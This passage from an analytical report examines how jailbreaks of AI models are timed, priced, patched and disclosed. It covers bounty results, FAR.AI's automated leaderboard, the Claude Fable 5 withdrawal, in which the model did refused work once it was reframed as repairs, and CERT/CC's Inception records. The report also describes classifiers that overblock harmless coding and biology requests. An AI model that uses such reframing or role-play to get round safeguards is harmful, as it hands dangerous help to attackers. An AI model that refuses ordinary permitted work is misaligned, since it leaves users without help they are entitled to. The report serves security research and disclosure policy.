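| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 on average, for the universal ones |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100, for the universal one |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 on average |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

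The first design uses the same approach as the prototype, which had survived its own bounty. But the first design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and testers found four universal jailbreaks against it. The prototype probably did better largely because its refusal rate was much higher, though the questions also differed and the later testers may have been more experienced.

The third design's zero covers only the paid participants, since outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for it.

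The time to break a system can also be measured in different ways. The one serious weakness in the final design took its finder 30 hours, but all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours, most of them without success. Either number is fair to quote, though the second is almost 60 times the first. The institute's figures are closer in kind to the first, because they measure how long a successful search took.

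Ranking the designs by hours also gives a different order from ranking them by number of weaknesses. The second and third designs had nearly identical rates of serious weaknesses per attempt, but the people who found those weaknesses broke the third design faster on average. With only two weaknesses in one group and five in the other, that difference in speed could easily be chance.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

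Hours of expert work are hard to compare between teams, and few companies let outsiders publish comparisons of their models with those of rivals. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in California, has tried to avoid both problems by running the same automated attacks on several companies' models and estimating what an attacker would pay.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks in *AI Security Leaderboard*, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text. Most came from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote the material instead of copying it because they expected providers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely. They then randomly combined the blocks into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

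The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. The researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area, because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. Attacks that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to all 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area.

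| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The expert's knowledge helped a lot against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. But the expert mostly did better where random search already worked, and didn't uncover new kinds of weakness. This kind of expertise didn't help against the two stronger models.

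These counts are probably somewhat low. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the automatic graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant but not whether it was correct, so a jailbroken model may sometimes have given confident but wrong answers.

According to the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that works in at least one area. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes the broader claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that pulled harmful information from the model in every area tested. In biology, even the expert's attacks produced no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out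 the cost of building it.

For the two stronger models, the $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. The reasoning is roughly that if 1,000 random attacks all fail, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of every attack failing. An attacker would then need more than 300 tries on average, and perhaps no attack in the pool works.

That limit applies only to this way of searching. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against well-defended models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29, although the institute's experts had found one in April. OpenAI's updates may have patched that weakness, or attacks that don't adapt may be too crude to find what an expert can. The announcement itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not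 a clean bill of health", and a model with a clean result on FAR.AI's test may still be one that good attackers can break in an afternoon.

When the test finds jailbreaks, it gives useful evidence about repairs. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one. The company may have concentrated on biology, as others have done, and that work evidently didn't carry over to the other areas.

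### What the hours can and cannot show

The time it takes to break a model depends on what the attackers know when they start. The institute's result took only ten minutes because a suitable attack was already public. If the experts had tested the same model before anyone published that attack, its safeguards would have looked much stronger. The jailbreak for the second model took seven hours to invent, but the experts could presumably have repeated it in minutes.

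Attackers also get better. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If testers in 2026 need as long as testers did in 2025, the safeguards have probably improved. So the six hours for GPT-5.5 don't show that progress has stopped since the seven-hour result, especially as one test concerned cybersecurity and the other biology.

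A comparison would be fairer if the same people attacked an old model and a new one at about the same time, with some starting on the old model and others on the new one. FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks allows a similar comparison with less effort, but it lacks the adaptation that makes human testing valuable.

The other large unknown is how much an attacker's skill affects the time needed. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack, but this is reassuring only while the experts' methods stay private. Once a jailbreak is published, a novice needs only as long as it takes to find and copy it.

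Hours are even harder to interpret when the search is automated. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That would take a single chip about 80 years, but a company can run thousands at once, and there is no sensible way to convert the total into hours of expert work.

The time it takes to find a jailbreak also doesn't measure how much harm the jailbreak could do. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks considers what attackers gain over public tools, how many tasks the jailbreak unlocks, how easily they can use it and how easily they can discover it. Only the last is close to what the institute's search times measure. Using criteria of this kind, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable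 5.1, but this doesn't show how quickly testers found less serious ones.

Timed attacks are hard to use as evidence of whether patches last, mainly because the timing ends when the attacker succeeds. How long the jailbreak keeps working after that depends on how soon the company notices and can respond. It might be months for a jailbreak that took seven hours to find and less than a day for one that took ten minutes.

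A made-up case shows how the two times interact. Suppose a team of attackers always starts looking for a new jailbreak as soon as the company patches the last one. The share of the time in which they have a working jailbreak is

time until the patch ÷ (time to find a jailbreak + time until the patch)

If patches take two days, attackers who need ten minutes for each search have a working jailbreak 99.7% of the time. Attackers who need seven hours still have one 87% of the time, so making the search about 40 times as long helps little. If the company can patch within an hour, the figures fall to 86% and 12.5%. Stronger safeguards therefore help much more when the company can detect successful attacks and respond quickly. Anthropic says it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly because it needs the records to study and fix jailbreaks.

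Each new search might take longer than the last because the company has closed off the easier routes, or less time because the attackers have learned how the safeguards work. To find out, testers would need to time the same people attacking the repaired system after every patch. The GPT-5.5 test nearly provided a first such figure, but the institute could not check OpenAI's final repairs.

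## A case report: the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Companies rarely publish much about a single patch. Anthropic did in June 2026, after a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict the model and the company to withdraw it worldwide for almost three weeks. Anthropic's account includes dates, a block rate and an admission that the patch would inconvenience users, though people still disagree about whether the model had a flaw that needed patching.

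### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On the same day it gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

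Security specialists disliked the safeguards from the start. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complaining that Fable 5 rejected even innocent tasks such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another specialist, said that a request to write secure code was enough to trigger them.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said the jailbreak was not real. The government acted on a different finding, by researchers at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone.

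At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreigner access, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, which 董 relays in *美国“前沿模型武器化”思路“昭然若揭”*. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but gave no specific reason for the order.

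Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute that evening. The script got a reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time and, a minute later, an error message recommending Opus 4.8. Withdrawing the model, a crude form of patch, took a little over four and a half hours.

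### What the technique obtained

The fullest outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic sent her the Amazon report privately and asked for her opinion. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

By her account, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the same work as an ordinary repair job. They then did several steps by hand to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

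In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, the company says that Fable 5 identified a number of flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how someone could exploit the flaw. On June 12, Anthropic had mentioned only the discovery of a few minor flaws that were already known. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts it more strongly, saying that the researchers obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. (The article discloses that the company's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.)

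These accounts may well describe the same output. To test a security fix, a programmer often has to attempt the attack and check that it now fails. The same test shows that the attack works if it is run on the unpatched program. A defender and an attacker could therefore ask for the same code, and the request itself would give a classifier little basis for telling them apart.

### Whether it was a jailbreak

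The government said little in public about the technique. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that on June 14 a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns, which the official said had damaged trust in the company. By that account, the controls were at least as much a response to Anthropic's conduct as to what Fable 5 had produced.

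Anthropic called the finding a narrow jailbreak that had not exposed any ability unique to its strongest models. When it gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in the report, and all eight models it tried could produce the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also warned that if governments recalled models over findings like this, developers could hardly release new ones.

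Moussouris denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison, that this was "the model working as intended" for defence, and that Anthropic was not paying her. She argued that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. She and other security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. The other signatories had not read the report, so their support reflects how much they valued the model more than any judgement of the technique.

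Anthropic's description seems the most accurate of the three. Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers described it differently, so a safeguard did fail. Moussouris makes a good case that the safeguard should never have covered this work, but that is a criticism of what Anthropic chose to restrict.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that the output in the report was not dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers used it on code with known or planted flaws that weaker models could also find. Their success doesn't show whether the technique would have got Fable 5 to find flaws that weaker models can't. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published a test of that.

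### The safety margin

Anthropic explained the failure by reference to what it calls a safety margin. In a post after the model's return, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk work that professionals also do, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits
- lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find
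- harmless work, such as debugging and fixing simple flaws

The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups. Because they sometimes misjudge a request, Anthropic makes them stricter than this goal requires, so they also block much of the third group and some of the fourth. These extra blocked requests are the margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

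Invented numbers can illustrate how a margin protects against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and truly harmful ones score at least 80. If the system blocks everything above 75, an attacker can get an 80-point request through by disguising it so that it scores 70. If the system blocks everything above 50, the same disguise fails. But a borderline request that scores 55 would still get through if the disguise lowered its score to 45.

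In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had gotten into the margin without reaching the harmful requests behind it. The wider margin disadvantages people whose harmless requests score between 50 and 75.

### The patch

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. As before, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8.

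Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The patch therefore mostly changed which model a user could get this help from. That fits Anthropic's stated aim of stopping Fable 5 from giving attackers anything they can't get elsewhere, but it also makes the 99% figure very weak evidence of how much harm the patch prevented.

Anthropic did not say how many attempts the figure is based on, or whether they included reworded versions. The figure applies only to "the specific technique" in the report, so it does not show how well the patch works against other techniques.

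The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tried both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful outside confirmation, particularly because it comes from the department that had imposed the controls. But Anthropic's account gives no figures, and because the verdict covers both versions, it doesn't show how much the patch improved the safeguards.

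Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department ended the controls on June 30 after a review. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. The directive was lifted after eighteen days, by which time Anthropic had built the classifier.

The training may have taken much less than eighteen days, since that period also included meetings, a review of the evidence and the government's tests. On June 26, Lutnick had already let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in the talks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so a better classifier for Fable 5 can hardly have been the reason for his decision. The timing probably depended on negotiation at least as much as on engineering.

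The circumstances were also unusual. Anthropic had a written report of one technique, help from the people who found it, and a flagship product that it couldn't sell until the government was satisfied. An ordinary report may get a much slower response, as with the Claude loophole that was still open weeks after LayerX reported it. The episode shows that a company can patch a known technique within about two and a half weeks when it has strong reason to hurry, but not how long a patch usually takes.

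### Blocked requests and a model that seemed worse

Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This was hard to avoid because the researchers had got their results by asking for repairs, and Anthropic lists fixing simple flaws as harmless work. Patches raised refusals only slightly in the laboratory experiment by Peng and colleagues, but many of the attacks there, such as requests written in code, looked much less like everyday work.

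Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, so the best evidence of the harm to users is what they said. Within days of the return, some complained that Fable 5 had got worse, with tighter limits on coding tasks and refusals of basic biology questions. Anthropic replied on X that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 and that it would try to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately in the following weeks.

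paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a software blog, recalls that many users thought the model had become "dumber". An outside benchmark group took a day to work out that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The users had noticed a real change, but it was in the routing.

The patch can't explain all the complaints. Biology requests go through a separate classifier, which had been strict since the launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, reports that the company had narrowed that classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Palmiotti and Suiche had complained about the cybersecurity safeguards before the withdrawal. The public had used the original version for less than four days, so many people probably had only a rough idea of how it behaved.

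The wide margin also affected work unrelated to security. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although their weights are identical. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity safeguards intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance may account for part of the difference.

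Sending requests to a weaker model can create a security problem. In one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 against attacks on coding agents, 64% of requests went to a fallback model. All the successful attacks involved answers from the fallback, and none involved the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. As paddo points out, the requests that look most dangerous go to a model that is easier to attack. The test used hostile tasks, on which the classifiers are supposed to intervene, so a much smaller share of ordinary requests goes to the fallback.

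### Whether the patch held

No outside group seems to have published a retest of the 99% figure. Within two months of Fable 5's return, Anthropic also changed its rules in a way that makes such a test hard to interpret.

The security vendor MindFort notes that Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, let all users look for flaws in source code. Fable 5.1 has done the same since September 1, but it still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic considers those searches more useful to attackers, because attackers often lack the source code.

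When Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1, its automated attacker got the model to identify known flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to produce a working exploit. Anthropic commented that its current policy permits these outputs. By September, then, the company allowed much of what it had trained a classifier to block in June, so someone who succeeded with the Amazon technique on Fable 5.1 might not have bypassed any safeguard.

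Moussouris could reasonably take this as support for her view, though Anthropic had said all along that it would prefer to allow many of the requests in the margin.

The margin has narrowed twice since the return. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users of Fable 5.1 could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic had a commercial reason to narrow the margin. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic still kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks.

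Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that early tests showed about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1. If both figures measured the same thing, the rate would now be

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

or about a sixth of what it was for Fable 5. The two figures come from different measurements, so this is only a rough guide. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and the writing of exploits.

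Anthropic says neither change made the safeguards easier to break. It tested this for Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker that could call the model 400 times per task and go back to an earlier point when blocked. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. For Fable 5.2, Pogorelec reports only the company's assurance.

Testers from Trajectory Labs gathered better evidence about the underlying weakness. They spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. They never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the real aim. But in ten sessions they got useful pieces by asking for things that were harmless on their own, such as fixes and tests for those fixes. In four of those sessions they got a working exploit, each time with a second, weaker model supplying the decisive part.

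This looks a lot like what the Amazon researchers did, because each request was legitimate by itself. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could really fix this, and so far she seems to be right. The practical danger may be small, because Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results.

Anthropic's September finding of no critical-severity jailbreak applies to both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It is weak evidence about the June patch, however, because a technique that obtains only what weaker models already provide would rate very low on the company's severity scale.

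## Disclosure records and retests of reported jailbreaks

For most reported jailbreaks, unlike the one in Fable 5, the public record consists of a few dates, a general description and perhaps a statement that the company has dealt with the problem. People rarely test whether the jailbreak still works. The few published retests suggest that providers get quite good at stopping famous jailbreaks, but that close variants often still work.

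### The Inception record

By March 2025, the researcher David Kuszmar had reported a jailbreak he called Inception to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). This group at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of security flaws to the companies concerned and later publishes notes about the flaws. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes Inception as using nested fictional scenarios to get a model to drop its safeguards. The note also covers a second jailbreak, which Jacob Liddle reported.

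CERT/CC notified most of the companies on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published the note on April 25, so most companies had 50 days' warning and X had 17. It listed eight services as affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. It also listed all of them except Meta AI as affected by the second jailbreak.

CERT/CC reported that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but its note includes only DeepSeek's statement. Six other companies have entries with the status "Unknown" and no statement. Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot is on the list of affected services.

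DeepSeek's own entry gives its status for Inception as "Not Affected", which contradicts the list. In its statement, DeepSeek called Inception a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and said the model had made up the system instructions it seemed to reveal. So DeepSeek probably didn't mean that the prompts failed. It may have called itself unaffected because it didn't regard a jailbreak as a vulnerability in the usual sense. It promised to keep improving its protections but mentioned no specific fix.

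A reader of the note therefore can't tell which companies changed something, what they changed, or whether anyone tried the jailbreak again afterwards.

An earlier jailbreak from Kuszmar, called Time Bandit, has a slightly fuller record. It confused ChatGPT about which period of history a conversation was set in. According to *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology news site heise, Kuszmar had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. A further attempt with the news site BleepingComputer also failed, and only CERT/CC managed to make contact.

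CERT/CC notified OpenAI of the jailbreak on December 16, 2024 and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) 45 days later. When CERT/CC staff tried the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating its policies and then answered it anyway, several times in a row. Some part of the product had evidently detected the violation but didn't stop the model from answering.

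CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the Time Bandit vulnerability, but the statement it quoted from an OpenAI spokesperson is vaguer, thanking the reporter and describing constant work to make the models safer. Heise reports that BleepingComputer found the jailbreak still usable with a few small tricks after OpenAI's response. A patch fitted closely to the reported version would produce that result. Without success rates from before and after the patch, it's hard to know how much it achieved.

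### The retest of Inception

Kuszmar described his findings in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on July 14, 2026. He called for companies to slow deployment and be more open, and for large-scale research into language model safety.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report published on December 5, covers what happened next. Kuszmar had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. He argues that even the most basic blocklist should have been enough to stop them, and says Anthropic didn't answer his reports.

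If this is right, the fix failed the easiest test a patch can face, which is to stop the exact text that someone reported.

But the account comes from one person, and it doesn't give the Claude model he used, the number of attempts or the share that succeeded, which are needed to judge how serious the failure was. Together, the seven techniques produced some alarming material, including advice on enriching uranium for weapons, but the report doesn't separate Claude's output from that of other models. CERT/CC had rated both jailbreaks in its 2025 note as low in severity on their own. Anthropic applies its strongest classifiers to a few dangerous subjects, so a jailbreak could keep working on other subjects without having to get past them.

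It's also unclear what "resolved" meant. Anthropic may have closed the report without changing anything, perhaps because it judged the answers fairly harmless. Or it may have fixed the problem in a snapshot or classifier that it later replaced. Software engineers guard against the second possibility with regression tests, in which they keep the input that triggered an old bug and run it against every new release. An AI company could do the same with reported jailbreaks without much effort. Kuszmar's result suggests that Anthropic either didn't do this for Inception or didn't count the answers as failures.

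### Old techniques on live products

A broader retest comes from Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried well-known techniques on 17 popular web products, with results as of November 10, 2024. The team typed in its prompts by hand and read the answers, so it was testing the products as ordinary users meet them, including any filters. For each technique it wrote five prompts and tried each one five times, which makes 425 attempts per technique for each kind of harm:

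17 products × 5 prompts × 5 repeats = 425

"Do Anything Now", the most famous jailbreak of 2023, succeeded between 7.5% and 9.2% of the time, depending on the kind of harm. Other forms of role play succeeded between 48.5% and 69.9% of the time, and requests presented as part of a story between 52.1% and 73.9%. Since "Do Anything Now" is a kind of role play, its low success rate suggests that providers had trained their models against that persona, or filtered it, but had done much less about role play in general.

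Unit 42 also thinks providers probably targeted this jailbreak. The team has no earlier figures for the same products, so the size of the decline is uncertain. It did not name the products, so nobody else can repeat the test on a particular one.

The team reports that multi-message attacks generally worked better than single-message ones at eliciting harmful content, but this result depends on which techniques are averaged. The single-message average includes several techniques that hardly worked any more, while the multi-message average covers only the two most effective techniques the team knew. Storytelling, an old single-message technique, beat both of those multi-message techniques.

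Fixes also reach some products much later than others. An older trick, asking the model to repeat one word thousands of times, had made leading models reproduce pieces of their training data. By late 2024 it no longer worked on most of the products, but one was still vulnerable.

These results are two years old, and the strongest models have become much harder to jailbreak since then. But Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. FAR.AI's clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from about the same time don't necessarily conflict with this, because its leaderboard left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies.

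### Whether newer versions keep the protection

A jailbreak can come back if a new model resists it less well than the old one did. Wei, Shang and Bai (2026), in *Evolving Security in LLMs*, tested ten models from three families with four published attacks, using 500 prompts for each attack and no filters. These are the success rates for an older and a newer model from each family:

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
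|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in code | 77% | 57% | 51% | 71% | 83% | 71% |
| Automatically varied prompts | 16% | 89% | 88% | 97% | 39% | 44% |
| Fixed prompts that try to override the rules | 12% | 28% | 47% | 42% | 30% | 15% |
| Requests nested in another task | 52% | 77% | 81% | 87% | 95% | 52% |

GPT-4 Turbo resisted three of the four attacks better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer Llama was generally less resistant than Llama 2, and the success rate of automatically varied prompts rose from 16% to 89%. Wei and colleagues write that Llama 2 was safer against every attack, but their figures show that the smaller Llama 2 model did worse than its successor on requests in code.

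They suggest that developers may have given up some resistance to make the newer models more helpful. A weaker model can also look safer than it is, because it may fail to follow a complicated attack. All ten models are now old. Another language model judged the answers, and in a check against human labels it missed roughly one jailbroken answer in seven. The results still show that a developer can't assume a new version will be as resistant as the old one.

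Different defences helped against different attacks. For Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's LlamaGuard filter cut the success rate of automatically varied prompts from 89% to 17%, but lowered the rate for coded requests only from 57% to 35%. A safety instruction added to the prompt worked better against coded requests, cutting their success rate to 1%, but left the rate for automatically varied prompts at 35%. A company that patched one of these jailbreaks with one defence would therefore have learned little about whether it had stopped the other.

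### How this differs from reporting a software bug

Suppose a web server crashes whenever someone sends it an overlong address. An engineer finds the line of code that fails to check the length, adds the check and releases version 2.4.1. In a public notice, the developers tell everyone with an earlier version to upgrade. Anybody can send the same address to the old and new versions and confirm that only the old one crashes.

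A jailbreak works because of how training has shaped billions of weights, often together with a gap in a classifier, so there is no single faulty line of code to correct. Version numbers are also less useful than they are for ordinary software, because a service can change without getting a new name. The Inception note lists services by brand and doesn't specify any snapshots.

Many companies may also have the same problem without sharing any code. CERT/CC found that both jailbreaks worked on the affected services with almost identical wording. When many ordinary programs have the same flaw, it is often in a library they all use, and the library's maintainers can fix it once for everyone. AI companies have no shared component like that to repair, so each has to train or filter its own system, and one company's fix does not protect users of the other seven services.

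The hardest difference to deal with is that nobody has agreed on what counts as fixed. Imagine that a patched jailbreak still works once in every ten tries. The chance that ten tests in a row all fail is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so a tester who stops at ten would wrongly declare it dead about a third of the time. Getting that risk below 5% takes 29 tests, and they would cover only one prompt, one request and one snapshot.

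A useful disclosure record would give the model snapshot, the date, the number of attempts, and the success rate before and after the patch, for both the original prompt and reworded versions. Neither of CERT/CC's two notes does this. Companies would have to supply much of the information, and so far they have had little reason to. Reporting a 3% success rate after a patch would be more informative than reporting "resolved", but it would also publicly reveal that the jailbreak still sometimes works.

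### Proposals for better reporting

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers report flaws in AI systems on a standard form, that companies protect good-faith testers from legal action, and that a shared system send each report to every company the flaw may affect. Such a system would suit a case like Inception, where CERT/CC contacted the companies over more than a month.

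Anthropic has concentrated on how to rate a jailbreak once someone has reported it. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it published after Fable 5's return in July 2026, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score |
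|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Unreliable output that an expert has to sort through |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | Working on only one software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the known technique into a real attack | A need for skill in handling language models |
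| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | A need for months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret |

They add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, no matter how widely it works.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but one that does so today gains the attacker nothing because every scanner detects the flaw.

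Under this system, a jailbreak's rating can change while the model stays the same. It rises if someone posts the technique online and falls if rival models become able to do the same work. That makes sense for a measure of danger, but it means a lower rating is not evidence of a patch. The scale also covers only cybersecurity, so it excludes much of what CERT/CC feared from Inception, such as instructions for making drugs or weapons.

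Anthropic has also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. They therefore know where to send a report, which Kuszmar didn't when he first tried to reach OpenAI. However, the programme covers only one company's model, and its existence doesn't by itself show what Anthropic will do after receiving a report.

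While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that the US government run a permanent process for such reports. CAISI and the National Security Agency would collect each new jailbreak, reproduce it and its variants, and test it on models across the industry. They would then rate the risk, share the information within the government and decide how much to make public. They would also meet with the AI companies every month to judge whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

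The CNAS rating also has four axes. Three correspond roughly to parts of Anthropic's scale: universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and the number of people who can obtain it. The fourth, depth, is how far into a long task the jailbreak keeps working, and it has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's scale. The government would match its response to the rating, from asking for a patch to restricting the model to verified users or, at the extreme, cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

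Testing each jailbreak on every major model seems the most valuable part of this proposal. No company can easily do it alone, and it would fill in the entries that CERT/CC had to mark "Unknown". The weaker part is the government's control over publication. The National Security Agency breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it may sometimes want to keep a jailbreak secret. Companies and researchers outside the United States would also have less reason to trust the process.

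### Publishing or withholding

Someone who finds a jailbreak has to decide how much to reveal, and the usual arguments from software security only partly apply. In software, a finder commonly tells the vendor, waits for the fix and then publishes, which works because the fix normally removes the flaw.

In 2023, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and his colleagues told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about an automated way of generating jailbreaks before publishing it. Fast Company reported that this gave the companies time to block the specific attacks in the paper, but not that kind of attack in general. Kolter had already produced new ones and told Wired, "We have thousands of these." If the researchers had waited for a complete fix, they might never have published.

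The best argument for publishing a jailbreak is that companies can ignore a private report. Publication also lets other people check the finding and run tests like Unit 42's, which depend on published descriptions of the techniques. Companies that the finder never contacted can also learn from it.

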